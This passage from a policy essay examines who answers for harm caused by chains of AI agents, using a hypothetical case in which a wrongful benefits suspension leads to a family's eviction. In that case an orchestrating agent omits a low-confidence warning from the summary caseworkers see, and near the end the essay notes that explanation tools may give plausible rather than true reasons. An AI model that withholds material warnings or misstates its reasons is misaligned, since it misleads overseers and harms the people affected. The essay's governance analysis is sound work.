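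The framework starts from the position that organisations using agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA suggests dividing the work like this:

| Party | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Senior decision makers | Set the goals, permitted uses and limits on data, and decide how staff escalate problems. |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agents, and teach users how to use them responsibly. |
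| Cybersecurity teams | Set basic safeguards and regularly try to break the system. |
| Users | Take the required training, follow the usage rules and report problems promptly. |
| Outside suppliers | Agree terms on security, performance and data protection, and disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. |

Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Tying it to a supervising agent identifies who is accountable only if that agent's identity leads to a person or department.

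In one of the framework's examples, agents at the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for using the system responsibly and ensuring human oversight. One team advises on risks, another builds and maintains the system, and subject experts approve each draft. This separates responsibility for the whole system from responsibility for a single draft, a distinction the city in the benefits case never made.

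IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. If the approver can't be reached, or an agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse by default. Organisations should also track how often approvers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, which would have made the 40-second approvals in the benefits case stand out.

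IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short, and the family's warning was lost because this request was kept short. But IMDA says requests should include useful extra details, such as a confidence score. If the integrator had followed that part of the advice, the caseworker would probably have refused the request.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The framework recommends that organisations define their suppliers' obligations by contract, but does not explain how to divide a loss.

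### Responsibility that stays in one place

Splitting work among suppliers doesn't necessarily split the responsibility for it. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software directs the work, from the accountability boundary, where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it off and answers for it later. An orchestrating agent can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary. For example, a lawyer can have another company's agent look up citations but is still responsible for the brief.

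Whether the responsibility can move depends on two things:

- **Verification cost:** how hard it is to tell whether the result is correct and defensible.
- **Responsibility transferability:** how far a contract, a profession's rules or normal practice lets someone else answer for the result.

An organisation can buy work as a component if the result is easy to check and a supplier can answer for it. The organisation should keep control of the evidence, review and sign-off if the result is hard to check or the responsibility can't be transferred. Many tasks include both kinds of work. In the benefits case, the city could buy address lookups from a supplier, but it can't hand over its legal duty to decide benefits properly.

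Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "accountability assets" for what makes a result defensible, such as evidence logs, review routines and the right to sign off. If the integrator controls all of these, the city still has to answer for the suspension but may be unable to explain it.

They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move into informal instructions to agents. An instruction to keep summaries under 100 words in effect determines what caseworkers know about a family, though it looks like a matter of style. If the instruction exists only in a prompt, perhaps nobody is responsible for it, tests it or checks it against the city's policy.

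Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples but do not test it against data. Their argument is most convincing in fields such as law, auditing and medicine, where rules already make a particular person or organisation responsible. They accept that responsibility can become easier to transfer as certification and insurance develop.

### Contracts that allocate the loss

A contract can move the cost of a mistake from one party to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a chain in which A hires B and B hires C. If C's work causes a loss, A claims from B, because A has no contract with C, and B then claims from C. Whoever accepts a task answers for all of it, including any work done by a subcontractor.

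Suppose the city's contract makes the integrator responsible for its suppliers, and the shares of the €12,000 are still 50% for the city, 30% for the integrator and 20% for the vendor. The city pays the family and claims €6,000 from the integrator, which claims €2,400 of that from the vendor. If the vendor's contract caps its liability at €1,000, the integrator must cover the other €1,400.

A service that an agent finds during a task may come only with its own terms, which often disclaim liability. The family is not a party to any of these contracts. The contracts normally don't take away its legal rights, but they don't give it a claim against the integrator unless a term provides for one.

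### Liability firebreaks

Passing claims from one company to the next gets harder as the chain gets longer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore suggests liability firebreaks, named after the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading. At points set in advance by contract, an agent must do one of two things:

1. Accept full liability for everything downstream, so that the user doesn't have to pursue the other agents.
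2. Stop and ask the human who set the task for renewed authority.

An agent can't accept liability by itself, because it has no money and nobody can sue it. Its acceptance counts only if a company has agreed to be bound by it. Before relying on that acceptance, the other party should check which company it is, how much liability the agent may accept for it, and whether the company could pay. If no legal person has agreed to be bound, the agent should have to stop.

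Firebreaks should be stricter for actions that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting a database, than for reversible ones such as drafting an email.

The proposal's main weakness is that the company behind the agent can choose whichever option suits it. It may accept liability for easy cases and send the risky ones to a person. It could even have the agent stop every time and treat each renewal of authority as a transfer of blame. The approver would then become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. To discourage this, the contract could limit the responsibility of a person who renews an agent's authority to what they could see and had time to check.

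### A firebreak in the benefits case

In the benefits case, a better place for a firebreak is between the fraud score and the draft suspension, when the orchestrating agent still has the warning. The most obvious place is just before the payment stops, since a draft is easy to undo, but the caseworker's approval is already there, and by then the warning is missing from the summary.

Suppose the integrator accepts liability at that point. The caseworker still approves the suspension and the family is still evicted, but the city can recover its money without proving which agent made the mistake. Taken literally, "full" liability would make the integrator pay all €12,000, including the €6,000 the court assigned to the city for its own conduct. The integrator would probably insist on excluding that share. The contract should also say that "downstream" covers work the agent has already received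 from others. Otherwise the integrator could argue that the merged files and the fraud score came before the firebreak.

If the agent stops instead, an official sees the score, the files and the warning before anyone drafts a suspension. The official would probably refuse to go ahead, and the family would keep its home. This works only if the software shows the original warning, because the orchestrating agent could leave it out again if it writes its own summary for the official.

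Suppose the city handles 5,000 such cases and an official needs ten minutes for each file. Stopping every case would take 833 hours, which would cost about €33,000 at €40 an hour. If 1 in 1,000 cases would otherwise end in a wrongful suspension, five families would lose a total of €60,000. The firebreak would save more than it costs if officials caught at least three of the five.

A cheaper version would stop only the cases that carry a warning. If 5% did, officials would read 250 files in about 42 hours, at a cost of roughly €1,700. They would also be less likely to tire and approve everything. But this version would miss any error that no agent had flagged. Both versions would delay some justified suspensions, so the city would keep paying some people who weren't entitled to the money.

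### Bonds and insurance

A company that accepts liability may not have the money to pay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that whoever takes on a task deposit a bond with a neutral holder before starting. A customer who wants to challenge the result must do so within a set period and deposit a matching amount. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the bond is returned.

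This suits small jobs between companies better than benefits decisions. The family isn't the customer, so it couldn't make the challenge, and it might not be able to afford the matching deposit anyway. The eviction could also come after the period had ended, when an error would affect only the agent's reputation score. A €12,000 bond for each of 5,000 open cases would tie up €60 million.

Insurance is much cheaper because it pools the risk. With one €12,000 loss per 1,000 cases, an insurer would expect to pay out €12 per case and would add its costs and profit to the premium. But pooling works less well if many mistakes happen at once. If hundreds of customers use the same model, a faulty update could cause losses for all of them in the same week.

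The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares compulsory insurance for AI developers or deployers to compulsory car insurance, which guarantees victims a minimum level of protection. Insurers' willingness to offer it is still unclear. In an interview with EconoFact (2026), Josephine Wolff asks whether they will cover AI risks under existing policies, sell separate ones as they did for cyberattacks, or leave a gap in coverage.

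Legal uncertainty is one obstacle. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the liability scholar Lior says experts are divided among product liability, negligence and strict liability. Lior prefers strict liability, which requires no fault. For example, the owner of a tiger that escapes and bites someone has to pay, however careful the owner was. With a similar rule for AI agents, insurers would know in advance whose losses they were covering.

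Liability insurance pays only what the insured person or company legally owes. If the law doesn't make the vendor pay for the family's purely financial loss, the vendor's insurer doesn't have to pay for it either. Compulsory insurance therefore has to come with a rule that makes someone liable.

### Holding the group itself responsible

All of these proposals look for a person or company to answer for the agents. The philosopher Christian List has explored whether the agents could answer for themselves as a group. In an interview in Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, List gives three conditions for any agent, including a group:

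1. It has a representation of its environment.
2. It has goals.
3. It can interact with its environment to pursue those goals.

A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square doesn't. Groups of AI agents could also qualify, according to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). A closely coordinated team that revises its own plans would be a better candidate than the benefits chain, which mostly follows fixed steps. But being an agent isn't enough to be responsible, and *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) attributes responsibility only to groups that qualify as moral agents.

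The idea comes from cases where companies caused harm. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed appropriate. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap, for example by taking its assets or its permission to operate. The people involved can still be responsible for carrying out, authorising or designing the company's actions.

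Unlike a company, a group of AI agents usually has no assets to take, a problem List also raises in the interview. A fine wouldn't make the group poorer or give it a reason to be more careful. Authorities could withdraw the agents' permission to operate, which might protect other people but wouldn't compensate the family.

Lawmakers could give AI systems legal status and money of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea. Such a status could also let a company put its riskiest agents into an entity with too little money to pay victims.

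List's more practical proposal is that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if its makers have designed it to be moral or someone has agreed in advance to take over its liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that the moral design requirement is too demanding, and that a transfer agreement fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent reasons to hold the group that accepts it responsible. The objection to transfer agreements is serious if the aim is to assign blame, but less so if the aim is compensation, because the family needs someone who has promised to pay and can afford to, even if that person or group did nothing wrong.

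## Which EU rules carry over to agent chains

In composite procedures, EU law relies on rules about which authority must defend the result, which court can review it and who pays. Nobody agrees in advance to answer for everything. Five of these rules look useful for agent chains, but the comparison below is an argument by analogy, not a statement of current law.

| Rule | Example in EU law | What made it work | Do agent chains have this? |
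| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review comes at the end but reaches every earlier step. | *IBM* | One court could examine the whole procedure. | Rarely, unless contracts and logs provide for it |
| The party with real discretion answers for the whole. | *Berlusconi* | Legislation showed who was free to decide. | Often on paper, less often in practice |
| People can challenge a step that binds the next one. | *WhatsApp* | The law made the step binding, and a court could hear the challenge. | Some steps bind in practice, but few bind in law |
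| An early defect can undermine the outcome. | *Mediocurso* | A court could annul the final decision. | Yes for most official decisions, no for acts that nobody can reverse |
| The victim need not identify which participant was at fault. | *Kočner* | A special law made both authorities liable for the whole loss. | Partly, where the harm involves personal data |

### Public bodies and companies

Some of these rules may bind a public body directly. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that authorities using AI must still follow the principles of good administration, such as giving reasons and hearing the people affected. These principles bind EU bodies, and national authorities when they apply EU law. They do not bind a city paying a purely national benefit, but national administrative law usually imposes similar duties.

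For companies, most of the rules are only models for contracts or new legislation. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat English administrative law the same way in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They borrow its method of reviewing the whole process that led to a decision, but do not argue that companies should have to meet public-sector standards.

Some official procedures already look like agent chains. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which screens visitors who don't need a visa. On paper, it works like this:

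1. The traveller applies online.
2. Software compares the application with police and migration databases, and with "screening rules" that predict risk from details such as age range, nationality and occupation.
3. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically.
4. If something matches, a central unit at Frontex checks that the match is correct.
5. If it is, a national unit in one member state assesses the application and decides.

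The EU's rules on composite procedures apply here directly. The traveller can appeal a refusal in the country that issued it. But Frontex writes the screening rules, so a national court that doubted one would probably have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The refusal also gives only grounds from a fixed list. Karaiskou and Vavoula warn that poorly justified refusals could make mistakes harder for travellers to challenge.

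### Reviewing the whole chain at the end

Making people wait for the final decision before they can bring a challenge, as in *IBM*, is fair only if the reviewer has power over every earlier step and a record of what happened at each one.

In the benefits case, the family could appeal the suspension, but the official hearing the appeal could not make the vendor open its files unless the city's contract allowed it. Cobbe and colleagues mention someone in Australia who could not find out how software had calculated a rent subsidy, because the system belonged to another company.

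With the records, the appeal officer would not need to understand how the language model works. Cobbe and colleagues explain that under English law, officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and must not rely on incorrect facts. The suspension breaks all three rules, because the caseworker never saw the warning and the score depended on a stranger's file and an old address. The officer could discover this by comparing what went into each step with what came out.

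Record-keeping also has to begin before the run starts. Cobbe and colleagues divide an automated decision into stages, from commissioning the system to audits and disclosure. The commissioning papers would show who chose to have caseworkers approve suspensions from a summary. Organisations should also record what their staff actually do, since this often differs from the official procedure. For example, the city's manual might tell caseworkers to open every file when in practice they read only the summary.

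People affected by a decision also need access to these records. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their file when they deal with EU bodies, and Galetta and Hofmann write that this holds even if several national authorities contributed to the file. They want this access to cover the specific data an automated system used. A similar right in the benefits case would let the family see the vendor's inputs as well as the city's papers.

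*IBM* carries over badly in one respect, because IBM could wait for the end of the procedure, while a family that waits for its appeal may lose its home first. The city should therefore send the family the evidence before stopping the benefit, and keep paying until someone has considered the family's reply. The family would know at once that the address was out of date and that half of the file described someone else.

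### Making the real decision-maker answer

In a series of cases about the European Social Fund, which pays for training and employment projects, the Commission had cut grants after national authorities proposed the cuts. The EU judges held the Commission legally responsible to the recipients because it had made the decision, regardless of who had proposed it. They rejected the Commission's argument that the recipients should sue in national courts.

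A court can apply this rule by checking in the legislation whether the Commission was free to refuse. Agents have no such legal powers. An orchestrating agent may shape the result most, but a company or public body sets its permissions, and the agent can't defend the result in court. The rule therefore has to hold an organisation responsible.

Responsibility also should not fall on the caseworker just because the caseworker was allowed to refuse. Galetta and Hofmann describe how the discretion of the official "pushing the final button" can become an illusion. The official often can't repeat the system's search by hand. Under EU law, the institution answers for the decision, not the official who signs it. By the same logic, the city should answer to the family. The city could have rejected the vendor's score, given caseworkers more time or stopped using the chain.

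The integrator designed the approval step, but the city is the better candidate because it accepted that design and only it has the legal power to suspend a benefit. English law also allows officials to take advice but not to hand over their decisions entirely.

To apply the rule to a chain, the city would have to state in advance who decides and then check that this is true in practice. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that American agencies would have to compile before relying on an AI system. Among other things, the dossier would record whether the system advises or decides, which outputs people review, and whether reviewers use their discretion. If caseworkers approved test cases with obvious errors as readily as any others, the city could not honestly describe its system as advisory.

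This gives the family one place to go for an explanation and a correction, but it does not determine how much of the cost the city can recover from its suppliers.

### Challenging a step that binds the next one

WhatsApp could challenge the European Data Protection Board's decision because the Irish authority had to follow it. ETIAS has both binding and non-binding steps. The national unit must refuse an application if the traveller's details match certain alerts in the Schengen Information System, but it must make its own assessment if they match only a screening rule. By the logic of *Borelli* and *WhatsApp*, a traveller refused because of an alert needs a way to challenge the alert itself, while a traveller refused after matching only a screening rule may need only an appeal against the refusal.

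An agent's output rarely has legal force, but it can still determine what happens next. Software may turn a score into a suspension automatically, or people may follow the score almost every time. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice treated a score that people follow this closely as a decision under data protection law. A city could test for this by having caseworkers decide a sample of old cases again with only the score changed. If their answers nearly always change with the score, the score is effectively the decision.

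People should then be able to challenge that step directly. Whoever produced it would have to tell them about it, show them the data and correct any mistakes. This right should cover only steps that determine the result, since a chain may produce hundreds of searches and drafts for a single case.

In the benefits case, the fraud score probably doesn't qualify, because the caseworker would have refused if they had seen the warning. The orchestrating agent's summary is more likely to qualify, since the caseworker had little other information. A right to challenge only the score could therefore miss the step that did the most damage. The city should send the family the summary the caseworker sees and the evidence behind it.

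A second challenge can also produce a conflicting result. According to MediaLaws, the Court of Justice in WhatsApp's case relied on the duty of EU and national courts to cooperate to keep the parallel lawsuits consistent. A city and its vendor have no such duty, so the vendor might withdraw a wrong score while the city refuses to restart the payments. Their contract should therefore require the city to reopen any decision based on a score that the vendor has withdrawn. *Jeanningros* sets a similar rule for EU authorities whose decisions depend on an invalid national act.

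### Tracing an early defect to the outcome

An early mistake can have what *Derivative illegality in European composite administrative procedures* calls a "contamination effect", but that effect has limits. Galetta and Hofmann cite a 2014 ruling on customs duties in which the Court of Justice said that a breach of the right to be heard leads to annulment only if the outcome could have been different without the breach.

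To apply this test to a chain, the appeal officer should correct every known mistake at once and then ask whether the city could still have suspended the benefit. Either data error alone was enough to put the family's score above the cutoff, so neither would seem to matter if the officer corrected them one at a time. With all known mistakes corrected, the score would fall below the cutoff, so the city could not have suspended the benefit.

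The test also requires a reliable record of which results depended on which data. Galetta and Hofmann argue that authorities already have a duty of care to base decisions on the most complete and accurate information possible, and that they should document the data behind each automated decision. With such records, the city could search for every other case that used the same merged file, which would be difficult with paper files. A bad instruction would affect many more people. If the orchestrating agent routinely dropped warnings to keep its summaries short, the city would have to recheck every suspension that caseworkers had approved from those summaries.

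Annulment can reverse the suspension but can't give the family its old home back. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes the arrival of agents as a shift from systems that produce outputs to systems that act, and many of those acts, such as deleting a database or sending a confidential email, are hard to reverse. When an act is hard to reverse, someone has to check the earlier steps before the agent acts, because afterwards compensation is often the only remedy left.

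### Paying a victim who can't say who was at fault

The rule in *Kočner* came from Europol's founding law, so victims can't assume that it applies to other chains.

The closest existing rule is Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers companies and public bodies. If the family proved that merging the files broke the GDPR and caused the eviction, it could claim the full €12,000 from the city without showing which supplier's software was at fault. But Article 82 doesn't apply when no personal data is involved, such as when a purchasing agent floods a company's website with orders.

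Lawmakers could extend the rule to those cases, but agent chains lack some of the features that made it manageable in *Kočner*. That case had only two possible defendants, both public bodies that could pay, and Europol's board could divide the cost between them. An agent that finds its own tools may involve dozens of companies, some of them insolvent or hard to identify.

A new law would therefore have to define who belongs to the chain. A very broad definition could make a mapping service liable for an eviction because an agent had used it to look up an address. A fairer law would make the deployer pay first, require it to carry insurance, and let it recover money from suppliers that had breached a duty. Victims would then need to identify only the deployer, but in the example of the flooded website, even this may be impossible unless the agent carries an identifier that leads to its owner.

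### A broken standard that nobody checks

The gap in EU law can carry over too. Suppose the fraud-score vendor's internal standard bans scores based on addresses more than a year old, but its system uses an older address to score the family. The breach could escape review, much as the Portuguese ministry's failure to hear a municipality about a fish farm did.

| | Fish farm | Benefits case |
| --- | --- | --- |
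| Rule broken | The national right of municipalities to be heard | The vendor's ban on old addresses |
| Who reviews the outcome | The EU courts | The city's appeal officer |
| Why they can't deal with the breach | They don't apply Portuguese administrative law. | The officer applies benefits law and has no access to the vendor's standard. |
| Who knows the rule | The Portuguese courts | The vendor's auditor |
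| Why they don't deal with the breach | They can't review a non-binding draft. | The auditor checks a sample of scores and never hears about the eviction. |

The appeal officer could still restore the benefit because the address was wrong. But nobody would find out that the vendor had ignored its own safeguard, so the same thing could happen to other families.

This may become more common as public rules rely more on private ones. *New Regulatory Approaches under the EU's Legislation on Digitalisation* (Hofmann, 2025) finds that EU digital laws increasingly combine composite procedures with industry standards and audited self-regulation. In Hofmann's view, the resulting system is complex and often leaves the position of individuals unclear.

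Caputo's plan for American agencies could also widen the gap if courts applied it carelessly. Under "deference to audit", courts would check whether an agency had properly audited its AI system instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. This saves work because one audit can support many decisions. But Galetta and Hofmann insist on separating the lawfulness of a system from the lawfulness of each decision made with it. A scoring system that is right 99% of the time might pass its audit and still be wrong about a particular family, so passing the audit shouldn't settle an individual appeal.

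The gap is much easier to close in the benefits case than in the EU. The EU probably needs a Treaty change to close its own gap fully, while a city can write the vendor's standard into its contract with the vendor, give the appeal officer a copy, and send every successful appeal to the vendor's auditor. The city could also set up a board with the integrator and the vendor, similar to the joint review boards suggested in *An Administrative Crack in the EU's Rule of Law*. Each member would know some of the rules, and the family could still challenge the city's final decision in court.

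A vendor held responsible for its own standard may write a weaker one, so the city should set minimum requirements itself, such as how recent an address must be.

### No common court

EU law can divide cases between courts because those courts already exist and have ways of working together, such as a national judge referring a question to the Court of Justice. Companies in an agent chain have no similar arrangement for their disputes. The integrator may be in Berlin, the model provider in California and the vendor in Singapore, and their contracts may send disputes to different courts or private arbitrators. A judge hearing the family's claim against the city can't ask an arbitrator in Singapore whether the vendor broke its contract.

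The city can reduce this problem by requiring the integrator and all its suppliers to accept the same court and share evidence with it. This works only for suppliers that have signed, so the city would also have to stop its agents from using any other service. That limits what the agents can do, but it seems reasonable when a family's income is at stake.

### Chains that change while running

EU legislation sets the stages of a composite procedure in advance, so people can work out who should have done what, but an agent may choose a different sequence of tools for each case.

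In a case about screening airline passengers, the Court of Justice held that the law's requirement of pre-determined criteria ruled out self-learning systems that could change those criteria without human intervention or review. Galetta and Hofmann think the ruling excludes only technology that leaves people without enough information to review a decision. On either reading, an authority would have trouble defending an agent that had changed the grounds for suspending a benefit without anyone noticing.

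Caputo proposes that some updates to an AI system should count as amendments to the rule it applies, which would require the agency to go through a new public procedure. This would cover a new version of the vendor's scoring system, but not an agent that takes different steps from one day to the next with the same software. To limit that variation, the city could fix the important steps, such as checking identity and showing warnings to the caseworker, and let the agent choose only the details. Similarly, under American law, Congress can delegate power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies this principle to AI.

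Even planned changes make review harder. EU officials must revise the risks behind the ETIAS screening rules at least every six months, so a traveller who appeals late may be disputing a rule that no longer exists. The reviewer needs the version that applied when the traveller was screened.

### Stated reasons and real ones

American agencies must give their true reasons for a decision and can't invent better ones afterwards. In a 2025 paper, Caputo suggests requiring reasons from AI systems too, and hopes that tools for inspecting their reasoning might eventually offer more assurance than people get from human agencies. Caputo calls this analysis preliminary. A basic obstacle, which Caputo acknowledges in a 2026 article, is that an advanced model's reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of internal activity that people can't yet interpret.

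Some developers try to get around this with a second program that works backwards from the result to a possible reason. Galetta and Hofmann warn that this program may give the reasons it was trained to treat as legitimate instead of those that influenced the decision. Officials can do the same, but a program can produce thousands of convincing explanations a day.

Reviewers should therefore give more weight to the information an agent received and passed on than to its explanation of its actions. For example, the orchestrating agent might state that all the evidence pointed to fraud. If the log shows that it received a low-confidence warning and omitted it from the summary, the appeal officer can overturn the suspension without knowing why the agent left it out.
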